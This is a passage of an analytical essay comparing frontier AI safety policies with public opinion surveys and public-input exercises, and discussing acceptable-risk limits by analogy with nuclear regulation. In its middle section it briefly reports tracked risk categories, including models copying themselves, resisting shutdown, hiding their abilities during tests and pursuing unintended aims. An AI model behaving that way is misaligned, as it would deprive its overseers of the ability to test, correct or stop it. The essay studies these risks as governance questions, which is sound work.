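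The teams also had practical problems. Many found that opinions changed often, even from one day to the next, though some of this may be noise rather than people changing their minds. Some found that the participants they recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and most struggled to reach people with poor internet access. A team in the Philippines struggled to transcribe discussions because speech recognition tools worked badly in local languages. The people who are hardest to include are probably also the ones whose views a technology company knows least about.

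OpenAI responded by setting up a team to build public input into its models. It reported in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that pilot studies with around 1,000 people had informed some changes, and it published the results of a fuller exercise, *Collective alignment*, in August 2025. In that exercise, about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the US, each reviewed between 5 and 20 contested prompts. They ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their choice. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec and looked for places where the two rankings differed.

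The participants agreed with the model's rankings, which were based on the Spec, about 80% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that the Spec wasn't far out of line with these participants' views on the prompts that OpenAI chose. It is weaker evidence about the text itself, because OpenAI had trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, and the agreement might have come partly from that training. The participants also had to be able to read English, so the sample left out most of the world's population.

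Where the rankings differed, a researcher or a model drafted changes to the Spec and OpenAI's staff reviewed them. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) reproduces one change OpenAI adopted. The old text allowed "general persuasive political content", while the new text allows political content for "an unspecified or broad audience", whatever the topic, politician or party. Many participants also wanted the model to write political messages tailored to particular groups, but OpenAI declined because of the danger of large-scale political targeting. A large share supported erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI put off until it had better safeguards. OpenAI didn't ask the participants whether its final wording was what they had meant.

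*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) used the same exercise to find out why people preferred some answers to others. Participants rated criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10 and could add their own. The researchers published the full set and a short version, which keeps up to four popular and compatible criteria for each prompt. For a prompt about the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, for example, the short version leaves out both a participant's request to include the Islamic context and a criterion that ruled out religious commentary unless the user asked for it.

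Hitzig and colleagues then tested the criteria on new answers with 982 people. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a guess. The scores agreed with the crowd's average ranking about 75% of the time. So a company may find it much easier to satisfy the public on average than to satisfy a particular person. OpenAI released the data for research and stressed that the criteria reflect the participants' views, not its own.

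Meta has preferred deliberative forums. In 2023 it and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab convened about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants discussed chatbots in small online groups and answered questions before and afterwards. Majorities supported letting chatbots seem human and draw on past conversations, if users knew about it. The Stanford lab has since organised a joint forum for several companies, including Meta and Microsoft, about AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. A joint forum makes it harder for any one company to bias the questions, though all the sponsors want people to welcome agents.

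### Asking people what they hope for and fear

Anthropic has recently asked broader questions using Anthropic Interviewer, a tool in which Claude conducts interviews and helps to analyse them. Anthropic first tested it on 1,250 professionals, of whom 1,000 came from the general workforce, 125 were scientists and 125 worked in creative fields. Anthropic tells participants beforehand how it will use their answers, and its researchers check the themes the tool identifies.

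The company then used the tool for its worldwide study of what Claude users wanted from AI. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* describes interviews in 70 languages, and The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* gives the exact number of people as 80,508, interviewed over seven days in December 2025. Participants also said what scared them and whether AI had delivered what they hoped for, and Claude sorted their hopes into categories. daily.dev's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 81% thought AI had already taken a step towards what they wanted.

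That figure would be surprising in a survey of the general public, but these people had all chosen to use Claude and then agreed to talk to it about AI. Even a large sample can't make up for the absence of everyone who avoids the product. Anthropic's later survey (2026) gives an idea of how much this can matter, since 54% of people who use AI at work every day worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who don't use it at all.

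Anthropic describes that survey, the Anthropic Public Record, as the first time it has spoken to the general public, although its constitution experiment had also recruited ordinary Americans. The polling company YouGov questioned 51,993 people aged 16 and over in November and December 2025, and Anthropic published the results in June 2026. Anthropic plans to repeat the survey regularly, which would help fill the gap in American tracking data.

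The national margin of error is only 0.6 percentage points, but that covers chance variation in who was sampled, not the effect of the questions or of using an online panel. Anthropic counted people as worried about a harm if they chose anything above the lowest point on a five-point scale, so the 64% worried about job loss includes people who were only "somewhat worried". A stricter cut-off would have given a lower figure. Anthropic also asked people to choose just three hopes but let them flag any number of fears, and it rightly warns readers not to compare the two sets of percentages.

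### Where the answers went

The table compares the subject of each main exercise with what the company did afterwards.

| Exercise | Participants | Subject | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI (2023) | About 1,000 Americans | Rules for a chatbot | One new principle for Claude 3 |
| OpenAI's grants (2023) | At least 500 planned per team | Mainly rules for chatbots | A team to collect public input |
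| Meta's forum on chatbots (2023) | About 1,500 people in four countries | Human-like chatbots and use of past conversations | General input to product design |
| OpenAI's collective alignment work (2025) | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Answers to contested prompts | Changes to the Model Spec, including a clearer rule on political content |
| Anthropic's global interviews (2025) | 80,508 Claude users | Hopes, experiences and fears | General input to Claude and its products |
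| Anthropic Public Record (2025) | 51,993 Americans | Hopes, fears and regulation | No specific change to a model or policy |

None of these companies asked participants to set a capability threshold or decide whether to release a model. Public input has had some effect on model behaviour, most clearly at OpenAI. In *Societal Impacts*, Anthropic makes the broader claim that it integrates its research findings into Claude's behaviour, new evaluations and product improvements. That may well be true, but an outsider can't trace a particular answer to a particular change. As for the Public Record, Anthropic calls its proposals for government regulation "relevant to these findings", which doesn't mean the findings shaped them.

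If the people in OpenAI's study had advised Kestrel's developer, they might have changed how the model answers a request for a campaign speech, but they would have had no say in whether eleven workable plans against four should trigger stronger safeguards. This is somewhat inconsistent with OpenAI's statement, in its 2023 call for proposals, that decisions about deploying the most powerful systems "must have strong public oversight".

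Public input on behaviour could overlap with a safety policy in one place, the Model Spec's rules that users can't override, some of which forbid the model to do things that could contribute to catastrophic risks. OpenAI's prompts touched on these limits as well as on tone and fairness. But OpenAI warned that the more authority a rule has, the less likely public input is to change it. The public therefore has the least influence over the rules that matter most for severe harm. If anything, the safety policy influenced how OpenAI used the public input, because its reviewers weighed the policy against what the participants wanted.

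The companies have some good reasons for starting with behaviour. A developer can reverse a bad rule about political speeches fairly quickly, and people can judge a chatbot's answer without special training. Setting a biological threshold requires technical knowledge and sometimes secret information, although participants in the imaginary Kestrel forum could say whether they accept a residual risk of 1 in 30,000 without having either.

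### Who controls the exercise

One objection is that the company usually chooses the questions and the participants, then decides what to do with the answers. It can ask about a chatbot's tone without asking whether it should be building the next model at all. VentureBeat's *Is OpenAI's moonshot to integrate democracy into AI tech more than PR?* questions OpenAI's motives in its title. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) makes the milder point that OpenAI kept the final say after surveying the public. OpenAI was aware of the danger from the start, as its 2023 call for proposals listed "participation washing", or consultation for show, among the things that can undermine a democratic process.

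The companies' record on what they ask the public is mixed. Anthropic asked Americans whether they trusted AI companies to make decisions about the technology, and published the finding that only 15% did. It also included slowing AI development as an option for making AI benefit humanity. A company that only wanted good publicity would probably have left those questions out. OpenAI gave up some control by letting grant teams write their own questions and including outside experts on the committee that chose the teams.

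OpenAI also defends how it uses the answers. It describes its exercises as early experiments that complement government regulation rather than replace it, and argues that participants who judge one response at a time can't see dangers that arise only at scale. This is convincing for tailored political messages, since one such message may look harmless while a million could distort an election. In both cases where OpenAI didn't follow the participants' preferences, they wanted looser rules than it did. Giving the public more power over AI companies, as some critics want, might therefore not always lead to more cautious rules.

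OpenAI did not design the study to explain the danger of mass targeting to the participants and ask them again, as a deliberative forum would have done. If they had still wanted tailored messages, the company would have faced disagreement from an informed group. Instead, it could attribute the difference to what the participants hadn't considered. OpenAI acknowledges that methods with more context and time for deliberation are needed, and that a process with so many automated parts may not seem legitimate enough.

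Publishing the data helps outsiders check the company's analysis, though they can't learn how people would have answered questions that weren't asked. A company could go further and say in advance what it will do with the result. Kestrel's developer might promise that, if most of the forum's members reject a residual risk of 1 in 30,000, it will either reduce the risk before release or publish its reasons for going ahead. The developer would still make the final decision, but people would notice if it ignored an unwelcome answer.

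## Which harms the policies cover and which harms people fear

Frontier developers limit their safety policies to a few catastrophic harms, whereas pollsters usually ask how AI will affect everyday life. Many people fear catastrophes too, but they tend to worry more about other harms, most of which the policies leave out. If Kestrel's developer asked 200 citizens whether they accepted its estimate of the risk from biological weapons, some of them would probably rather talk about their jobs or their children.

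### The harms in the policies

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all set capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for AI that speeds up AI research. Otherwise, the risks they cover differ somewhat.

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI measures its most capable models in three areas, which it calls Tracked Categories: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level for self-improvement when it helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very capable mid-career engineer would. The worry is that AI research could accelerate until new dangers appear faster than people can spot them and respond.

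OpenAI also promises to research five other areas but does not make the same commitment to measure them at each release. They include a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, and its tendency to hide its abilities during tests. Nuclear and radiological weapons are on this list because, according to OpenAI, nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information.

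Anthropic separates help with known chemical and biological weapons from help with new ones that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. It has another threshold for AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could sabotage their work in ways that make a later global catastrophe more likely. Another covers AI that could automate the work of large teams of top researchers. Anthropic mentions AI, energy, robotics and weapons development here because very fast progress in any of them could threaten international security.

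Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, automated AI research, and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. It also includes harmful manipulation, meaning the misuse of a highly manipulative model in ways that could cause large-scale harm.

Several of these risks involve a loss of control. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework defines this as situations in which people can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The definition also covers anything a model does by itself that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

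### What people say worries them

The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and far fewer expected a positive one. About seven in ten thought AI would make their personal information less secure, while 3% thought it would make their information more secure. About two-thirds said AI was advancing too quickly, and 2% said too slowly. Adults under 30 use AI more than older adults but were also more likely to expect harm from it.

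Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people's jobs than 2 years ago* (2026) reports that 71% of respondents in June expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Only 5% expected more jobs. Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) adds that worry about job loss is rising, and that young adults' concern about AI in general has kept climbing. TechRadar, reporting on the same survey, calls job loss most people's biggest fear. That goes a little further than the 71% figure, which measures a prediction, since someone close to retirement could expect fewer jobs without being personally afraid.

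The Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to press for AI regulation, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. It also reports that 52% of parents worried that their child might befriend an AI, and 69% that their child might start a romantic relationship with one. But respondents ranked AI itself well below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment.

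Europeans may be less worried about work than Americans. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a 2025 Eurobarometer summary in which over 60% of Europeans viewed AI and robots in the workplace positively, though 84% wanted careful management to protect privacy and keep decisions transparent. They also cite a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 71% of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. They point to Europe's stronger labour protections, which could well explain part of the difference, but the polls also asked quite different questions.

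AI experts are much more optimistic about AI than the public is. The Next Web (2026) reports that in a 2024 Pew survey, 56% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 17% of the general public. Among the public, 44% expected positive effects on medical care and 23% expected them on jobs. The people who write safety policies probably resemble the experts more than the public, so they may underestimate how many people expect AI to leave them worse off.

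The policies' focus on catastrophes reflects the priorities of a smaller group of specialists in severe risks, not those of the public or most AI researchers. Few of the researchers in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey named existential risk as their greatest worry.

### Everyday fears and catastrophic ones

Many people also worry about the harms the policies cover. Trippenbach and colleagues find that about 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, roughly as many as worry about jobs. In 2023, the Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to AI, found that 52% of Americans were concerned that AI might end the human race.

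In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested which of these worries would most move people to act, for example by signing a petition. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They showed each of 1,063 Americans 15 sets of four messages and asked them to pick the most and least compelling message in each set. A theme scored around zero if people picked it as the most compelling about as often as the least.

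Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did very well. Messages about weapons had modest success, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk came last overall. Mental health also did badly, mostly because of one unpopular message about an AI therapist. Without that message, the theme would have averaged about zero.

This is decent evidence about people's priorities, but it doesn't measure how afraid they are. A respondent who is very afraid of human extinction but worries even more about her job would make the same choices as one who finds both ideas silly, extinction more so. The result also depends on the messages tested, and the three about extinction may not include the best one someone could write.

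Trippenbach and colleagues sometimes claim more than their data supports. They call existential risk the lowest-performing theme across all demographics, yet report that it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. The respondents also did not sign anything. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but often saw retraining as their own responsibility, so a compelling message about unemployment might not lead to much political action.

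For the match between policies and public concern, I think the ranking matters less than it first appears.

A company that guards against engineered pathogens is addressing a harm many people fear, even if they would rather it addressed unemployment first. It matters more whether the company has made any commitment about the harms they rank higher.

### Where the companies deal with each concern

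The table shows where to find the main commitments on six common concerns. "Another document" includes usage policies, rules for model behaviour and published reports.

| Concern | Covered by | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Neither | Companies research the economic effects but set no condition for release |
| Children | Another document | OpenAI's protections for teenagers and its community safety report |
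| Privacy | Another document | Privacy policies and security programmes for customer data |
| Misinformation | Safety policy at Google, other documents at OpenAI | Google has a threshold for manipulation; OpenAI relies on behaviour rules, usage limits and misuse investigations |
| Weapons | Safety policy | All three companies have chemical and biological thresholds |
| Loss of control | Safety policy | All three address it, though many of OpenAI's measures are still exploratory |

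Job loss is the clearest gap between the harms people fear and the harms the policies cover. Anthropic's policy tests whether AI can replace the company's own research staff, but replacing other workers, such as accountants, wouldn't meet any threshold. The company will treat its threshold for automated research as met if its models could fully substitute for all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It chose this test because such models might make AI progress dangerously fast, not to address job loss.

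Developers' policies only partly address people's fears about privacy. A developer can promise to protect its customers' data, and OpenAI describes a security programme for doing so. But many of the people who told Pew that AI would make their information less secure may have been thinking of scammers, employers or governments using AI, and a developer's privacy policy does little to protect people from them.

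The policies also touch on the widespread feeling that AI is moving too fast. Anthropic's threshold for automated research can apply when AI progress doubles in speed. OpenAI's leaders go further in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026. They support limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, though they also consider it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Someone who told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly may have been thinking of a problem that a limit on superintelligence wouldn't address, such as chatbots reaching her children's school before the teachers were ready.

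### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI has published the test it uses to decide which harms belong in its Preparedness Framework, and it credits Meta's framework as one influence. It tracks a capability only if the resulting risk meets all five of these criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal path from frontier AI to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
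- **Severe:** a plausible scenario ends in the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or in hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the outcome at the same scale, at the same cost or with the same kind of attacker using the tools of about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm immediately, or it becomes inevitable because there is no feasible remedy.

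OpenAI concluded that persuasion doesn't fit the criteria, but it didn't say which criterion it fails. The judgments below come from applying the definitions, not from OpenAI.

| Criterion | Persuasion | Job loss | Harm to children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Measurable | In part | In part | In part |
| Severe | Usually not | Possibly | Only if separate cases count together |
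| Net new | Probably | Probably | Often not |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Disputed | No | Disputed |

Persuasion most likely fails the severity criterion. If a political operator used Kestrel to talk to two million voters and changed the minds of 1 in 100, that would be 20,000 votes, enough to decide a close election. Most people would call this a very serious harm, but nobody would have died and there might be no measurable economic damage. A campaign that persuaded people to refuse a vaccine during an epidemic could kill thousands, so persuasion might meet the criterion in some scenarios.

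The way OpenAI sorts other risks supports this reading. Its Research Categories cover capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet all the criteria, and they include nuclear weapons. OpenAI could have put persuasion there if the only problem were that it is hard to measure. It also left persuasion out of those categories, citing its "specific definition of severe harms."

Job loss could pass the severity test. If AI eliminated five million jobs that paid $60,000 a year, workers would lose $300 billion in wages annually. Employers and customers might gain much of that money, and OpenAI doesn't explain whether losses offset by others' gains count as damage. The last criterion clearly excludes job loss, because unemployment from AI would probably build up over months or years, and governments could respond with retraining, benefits or taxes. They might not do so, but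 OpenAI asks only whether a feasible remedy exists.

Harm to children is harder to classify. Trippenbach and colleagues describe intense public interest in the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager whose death led to a lawsuit over an AI chatbot. His death is irremediable, but it is one death. If 300 million young people used chatbots and 1 in 100,000 were gravely harmed as a result, the total would be 3,000, which is within OpenAI's definition because the harm doesn't have to come from a single event. But the scenarios OpenAI tracks involve attacks and runaway AI progress, not many separate cases of individual harm.

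The requirement that a harm be net new is another obstacle, because children could already encounter bullying, grooming and encouragement to harm themselves online in 2021. A chatbot that becomes a lonely child's closest confidant may be different enough to count as new, but a developer could reasonably argue either way. The lower threshold in the Frontier Governance Framework doesn't help much, because it refers to deaths from a single incident.

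OpenAI seems to have applied the criteria more generously to AI self-improvement. It calls the danger "potentially irremediable" and its severe consequences "hard-to-predict". A critic could say much the same about mass manipulation. OpenAI's best reply is probably that very rapid AI progress could weaken its control over every other risk, whereas a manipulated election wouldn't. That's a good reason to track self-improvement, but it also means that OpenAI decides what to list using judgement as well as the five criteria.

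### How persuasion left the framework and manipulation came back

Until April 2025, OpenAI assessed models' ability to persuade before releasing them. It then dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said it would instead rely on its Model Spec, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse, including influence operations.

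*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) collected reactions from outside experts. Oren Etzioni, founder of an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, called the change a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive, and he wondered whether OpenAI was putting revenue first. Courtney Radsch, an AI ethics researcher, argued that persuasion can be existentially dangerous to particular people, such as children or those living under authoritarian governments. In effect, she objects to the severity criterion, which is based on the number of victims and the dollar damage and ignores how vulnerable the victims are.

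An AI safety researcher with no ties to OpenAI, speaking anonymously, defended the decision. He said it was reasonable to deal with persuasion through the terms of service because it is hard to test before release and is a vaguer danger than help with a chemical attack. Persuasion can also do good. Goldman and Kahn mention research at Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. A threshold based only on persuasive ability could therefore hold back a model for an ability that is also useful.

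Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) took the opposite approach and announced a new threshold for harmful manipulation. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the threshold applies to models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour substantially and systematically in high-stakes situations. Google therefore does not treat every persuasive model as dangerous.

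Google has also tried to measure manipulation. Google DeepMind (2026) describes studies in which researchers record participants' attitudes, then randomly assign them to a comparison group without AI or to a conversation with a model, with or without explicit steering. The researchers then measure attitudes again and look for changes in behaviour. These studies weaken the argument that developers can't test for manipulation before release, but they don't refute it, because shifting opinions in a study doesn't show that a model could swing an election, and Google itself calls its threshold exploratory.

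In May 2026, OpenAI brought manipulation back in its Frontier Governance Framework. The framework lists influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns as a risk alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI wrote it to comply with EU and Californian law, so it more likely brought manipulation back because of the law than because it changed its mind about the five criteria.

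The new category has less practical force than the others. OpenAI describes three tiers of increasing danger for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, with examples of what a model could do at each, but it defines no tiers for manipulation. It says monitoring for manipulation after release may work better than testing beforehand. The psychologist who found that Kestrel was very good at persuading people not to vote could now cite the category, but without defined tiers she still couldn't show that the model had crossed a threshold.

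OpenAI's argument for monitoring has merit because an influence operation may consist of thousands of ordinary-looking messages, and investigators may recognise it only from the pattern across many accounts. But if the operator starts three days before an election, OpenAI may close the accounts after most of the damage is done. With a test before release, the company would at least learn how closely it needs to watch.

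Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn that it would be troubling if companies gave a risk lower priority just as their systems were getting close to posing it. OpenAI's reasons for the 2025 change don't prove that this happened, but it is harder for outsiders to check without a published threshold for persuasion.

### Is a narrow policy better?

The companies argue that safety policies work best when they focus on the worst dangers. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety measures deal with many lesser harms. Anthropic wants to keep its policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and Google says its framework complements practices that address other risks.

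This argument is strong for job losses. Suppose Kestrel's developer added a rule against releasing any model that could significantly reduce employment. Almost any useful model might break it, including one that helped a small clinic do its paperwork with fewer staff. The developer would have to stop releasing models or find ways around the rule, and employees who got used to working around one threshold might take the biological one less seriously. Governments, unlike companies, can provide unemployment benefits and change the tax system, so they are better placed to deal with most of the harm. A developer could still warn them early about what its next model can do.

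OpenAI's *Safety* page also lists an October 2026 report on disrupting "false front" operations, followed later that month by an updated Model Spec and a community safety report with new protections for teenagers.

But a harm covered in another document may not get the same treatment. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches a High threshold until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. A usage policy or a report on misuse can reduce harm considerably without giving anyone a reason to delay a model. It matters a good deal to parents whether the rules on teenagers include a condition for release or only a plan to improve the product later.

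The companies' argument is less convincing for children than for jobs, because developers can test for many of the dangers to children in advance and they control the product that could cause the harm. Kestrel's developer could run a thousand simulated conversations with distressed 14-year-olds and delay the consumer version until the model handled them well, while still giving hospitals access. It could put this condition in a separate child safety policy without lengthening the catastrophic-risk policy.

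Persuasion falls in between, because developers can test for it imperfectly, but much of the danger depends on who uses the model and how. Google includes it, which shows that a company can cover manipulation and still have a fairly short list of harms. Google's threshold is still exploratory, so it is harder to know whether it would ever lead the company to hold back a model.

OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework and may change the list of dangers it tracks. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework* reports that the company wants stronger monitoring, earlier safeguards during development and tougher controls on its most capable models. Those changes would mainly affect how OpenAI handles dangers already on the list, such as cyberattacks, and wouldn't by themselves bring back a pre-release test for persuasion.

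## How much risk counts as acceptable

Once a developer has listed a harm, it still has to decide how large a chance of that harm it will accept. In other fields, organisations usually set their criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage. They then identify and analyse the risks, compare them with the criteria, and add safeguards until the risks are low enough. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) describe this process and argue that the safety practices emerging for frontier AI often don't fit it and may even undermine it.

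The order matters because people find it easier to loosen a limit once they know the results. If Kestrel's developer had set no limit and its staff had estimated a residual risk of 1 in 3,000 a year with the launch already scheduled, someone would probably have found a reason to accept that risk.

### Limits for a nuclear power station

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects reactor designers to work out how often a fault could occur and how much radiation people would then receive. It states doses in millisieverts (mSv). People in Britain receive an average of two or three mSv a year, mostly from natural sources. The table gives the upper targets for faults that a plant's design must be able to handle.

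| Frequency of the initial fault | Highest dose to anyone on the site | Highest dose to anyone off the site |
|---|---|---|
| More than once in 1,000 years | 20 mSv | 1 mSv |
| Between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 years | 200 mSv | 10 mSv |
| Less than once in 10,000 years | 500 mSv | 100 mSv |

Suppose a pump fails about once in 500 years and the failure would give the plant's neighbours a radiation dose of 5 mSv. The target for a fault that common is 1 mSv, so the design misses it. The designer could add a filter that cuts the dose to 1 mSv, or fit a pump that fails only once in 2,000 years, for which the target is 10 mSv.

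These targets limit the dose that follows a fault, not the chance of death, so they aren't directly comparable with Kestrel's 1 in 30,000. EDF Energy's *Pre-Construction Safety Report* for a British reactor design includes a closer measure, the yearly frequency of accidents that could kill more than 100 people, immediately or eventually. Safety engineers call this societal risk, as opposed to the risk to any one individual.

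ONR also sets a much lower figure for each target, called the Basic Safety Objective, which is 0.1 mSv for people on the site. According to EDF Energy, risks at this level count as "broadly acceptable". The safety consultants Burnup and Smith explain that industries usually divide risk into three regions. Risks in the top region are unacceptable and those in the bottom are broadly acceptable. A risk in between is tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable, which means the operator must keep adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth.

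Kestrel's developer has one limit, 1 in 10,000 a year, so Kestrel passes with a residual risk of 1 in 30,000. Under a nuclear-style rule with a lower line at, say, 1 in a million, Kestrel would be in the middle region. If a cheap filter could halve the risk, the developer would still have to install it.

Britain's approach came partly from outside pressure. ONR traces it to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, after which Sir Frank Layfield recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, publish its thinking on risk. HSE did so in 1988, judging what was tolerable by comparison with other risks that society bears in return for benefits. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* later extended the method to other industries, after a consultation in which most comments were favourable. The nuclear figures may also be revised after public comment,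 since ONR has released its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) as a consultation draft.

Other industries do not share a single standard for acceptable risk. TÜV Rheinland's *Societal risk criteria*, a consultancy's guide, compares the upper limits that different regulators set for accidents with many deaths and finds that they vary by a factor of more than 100. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major hazards such as chemical plants, says that HSE's policy is not to enforce reductions in purely societal risk. An AI company that wanted to borrow a limit could see what the limits were, but it would have to choose among very different ones.

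### Thresholds for abilities instead of risks

AI developers mostly set capability thresholds instead of the limits on risk that a nuclear regulator would set. But the risk from a model depends on who tries to misuse it and how well the safeguards work, as well as on its capabilities.

Suppose that 20 people a year try to use Kestrel to make a weapon, and that without safeguards each would have a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a mass-casualty attack. Together they account for the 1 in 2,000 yearly risk that the staff estimated, which the safeguards cut to 1 in 30,000. If a new extremist movement raised the number of attempts to 200 a year, the residual risk would rise to 1 in 3,000, more than three times the developer's limit, even though Kestrel's abilities and the threshold they had reached would be the same.

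Developers still have a good reason to use capability thresholds, because they can test for abilities. They can give students a planning task and count the workable plans, but they have no comparable way to count future terrorists. A developer can also use both kinds of threshold by working backwards from a limit on risk. With 20 attempts a year and a limit of 1 in 10,000, each attempt can have at most a 1 in 200,000 chance of success, so Kestrel's safeguards have to stop at least four attempts in five. An outsider could then dispute the number of attempts or the limit itself, but would have much less to dispute if the developer only promised "sufficient" safeguards.

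Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It publishes a figure for severity, a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but no figure for the probability it would accept. The company promises not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds "acceptable levels" unless it adds measures that "sufficiently minimize risk". It defines neither phrase, so the standard is circular, with each phrase depending on the other for its meaning.

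OpenAI does limit its own discretion in some ways. It adds safety margins and records why it considers the risk acceptable and what foreseeable changes could undermine that reasoning. For Kestrel, the record might include the condition that the argument holds only while there are fewer than 50 attempts a year. OpenAI also uses the phrase "holistic judgment", but for how it decides whether a model has reached a threshold, which it does before deciding whether to accept the remaining risk.

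Anthropic weighs risks against benefits in its Risk Reports. This seems reasonable, because some risk is easier to justify for a model that speeds up cancer research than for one that writes advertisements. But this weighing doesn't require a fixed limit, and large benefits can justify a great deal of danger. If Kestrel's medicines would save 400 lives a year and an attack would kill 30,000 people, the lives saved would exceed the expected deaths as long as the chance of an attack stayed below 1 in 75 a year. Kestrel's fixed limit is more than 130 times stricter. Anthropic doesn't have to weigh risks and benefits this crudely, but outsiders would need to know how it weighs them to say whether they agree.

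### Why expected deaths may be the wrong measure

The calculation about Kestrel's medicines uses expected deaths, the number of people an event would kill multiplied by its probability. An event that kills 50 people and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year causes 0.005 expected deaths a year, or one death every 200 years on average. An event that kills 5 million people causes the same number of expected deaths only if its yearly chance is 1 in a billion.

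A developer that wanted to hold expected deaths constant would need a much stricter limit for larger events. Kestrel's developer applies its limit of 1 in 10,000 to any event that kills a thousand people or more. At that limit, an event with a thousand deaths contributes 0.1 expected deaths a year, and one with 5 million deaths contributes 500. This difference is a good reason to state several limits instead of a single one for all "severe" events.

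Even a limit that falls in proportion to the number of deaths may be too lenient for catastrophes, partly because many people consider 5 million deaths at once worse than 5 million separate deaths. Survivors of separate accidents still have hospitals, families and a working government, all of which a single catastrophe could destroy. Human extinction would also leave nobody to recover or learn from the mistake. *COMAH Safety Reports*, by the regulator HSE, quotes guidance that decisions about safety measures should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go".

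Some regulators build this aversion into their limits by drawing a line on a graph that shows how often accidents of each size may happen. As TÜV Rheinland points out, a steeper line favours designs that are less likely to kill many people at once. Suppose an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times rarer. If the limit for 50 deaths is 1 in 10,000 a year, the limit for 5 million deaths is 1 in 100 trillion a year. No one could show that an AI model, or probably anything else, meets such a limit.

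Estimates of very small probabilities are also unreliable because the analysis behind them may be wrong. Suppose Kestrel's staff calculate a 1 in a billion chance of an event that kills 5 million people, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that they have overlooked something and the real risk is 1 in 10,000. That possibility alone adds 1 in 10 million to the risk, a hundred times the figure they calculated. For the largest catastrophes, a developer may learn more by asking how its analysis could be wrong than by refining its estimate.

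There is also a case for judging risk by expected deaths. A person's life matters just as much whether they die alone or with millions of others, and a regulator that spends heavily on preventing one huge accident may have less to spend on preventing the small ones that kill more people in total. This argument is strong when accidents are frequent enough to average out, but weaker for an event that would happen at most once and leave no later years to average it against.

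Economists can account for the permanence of extinction in their models. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers a benevolent social planner facing a 10% chance of immediate extinction from AI. The planner would give up at least 70% of yearly consumption to eliminate that risk. Under other assumptions about how people value consumption, the planner would give up almost everything or prefer not to build the technology. These results come from the model's assumptions, not from asking people what they would pay, but they suggest that weighing AI's benefits against its risks doesn't necessarily favour the developer when the risk is extinction.

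### Adding a little to what already exists

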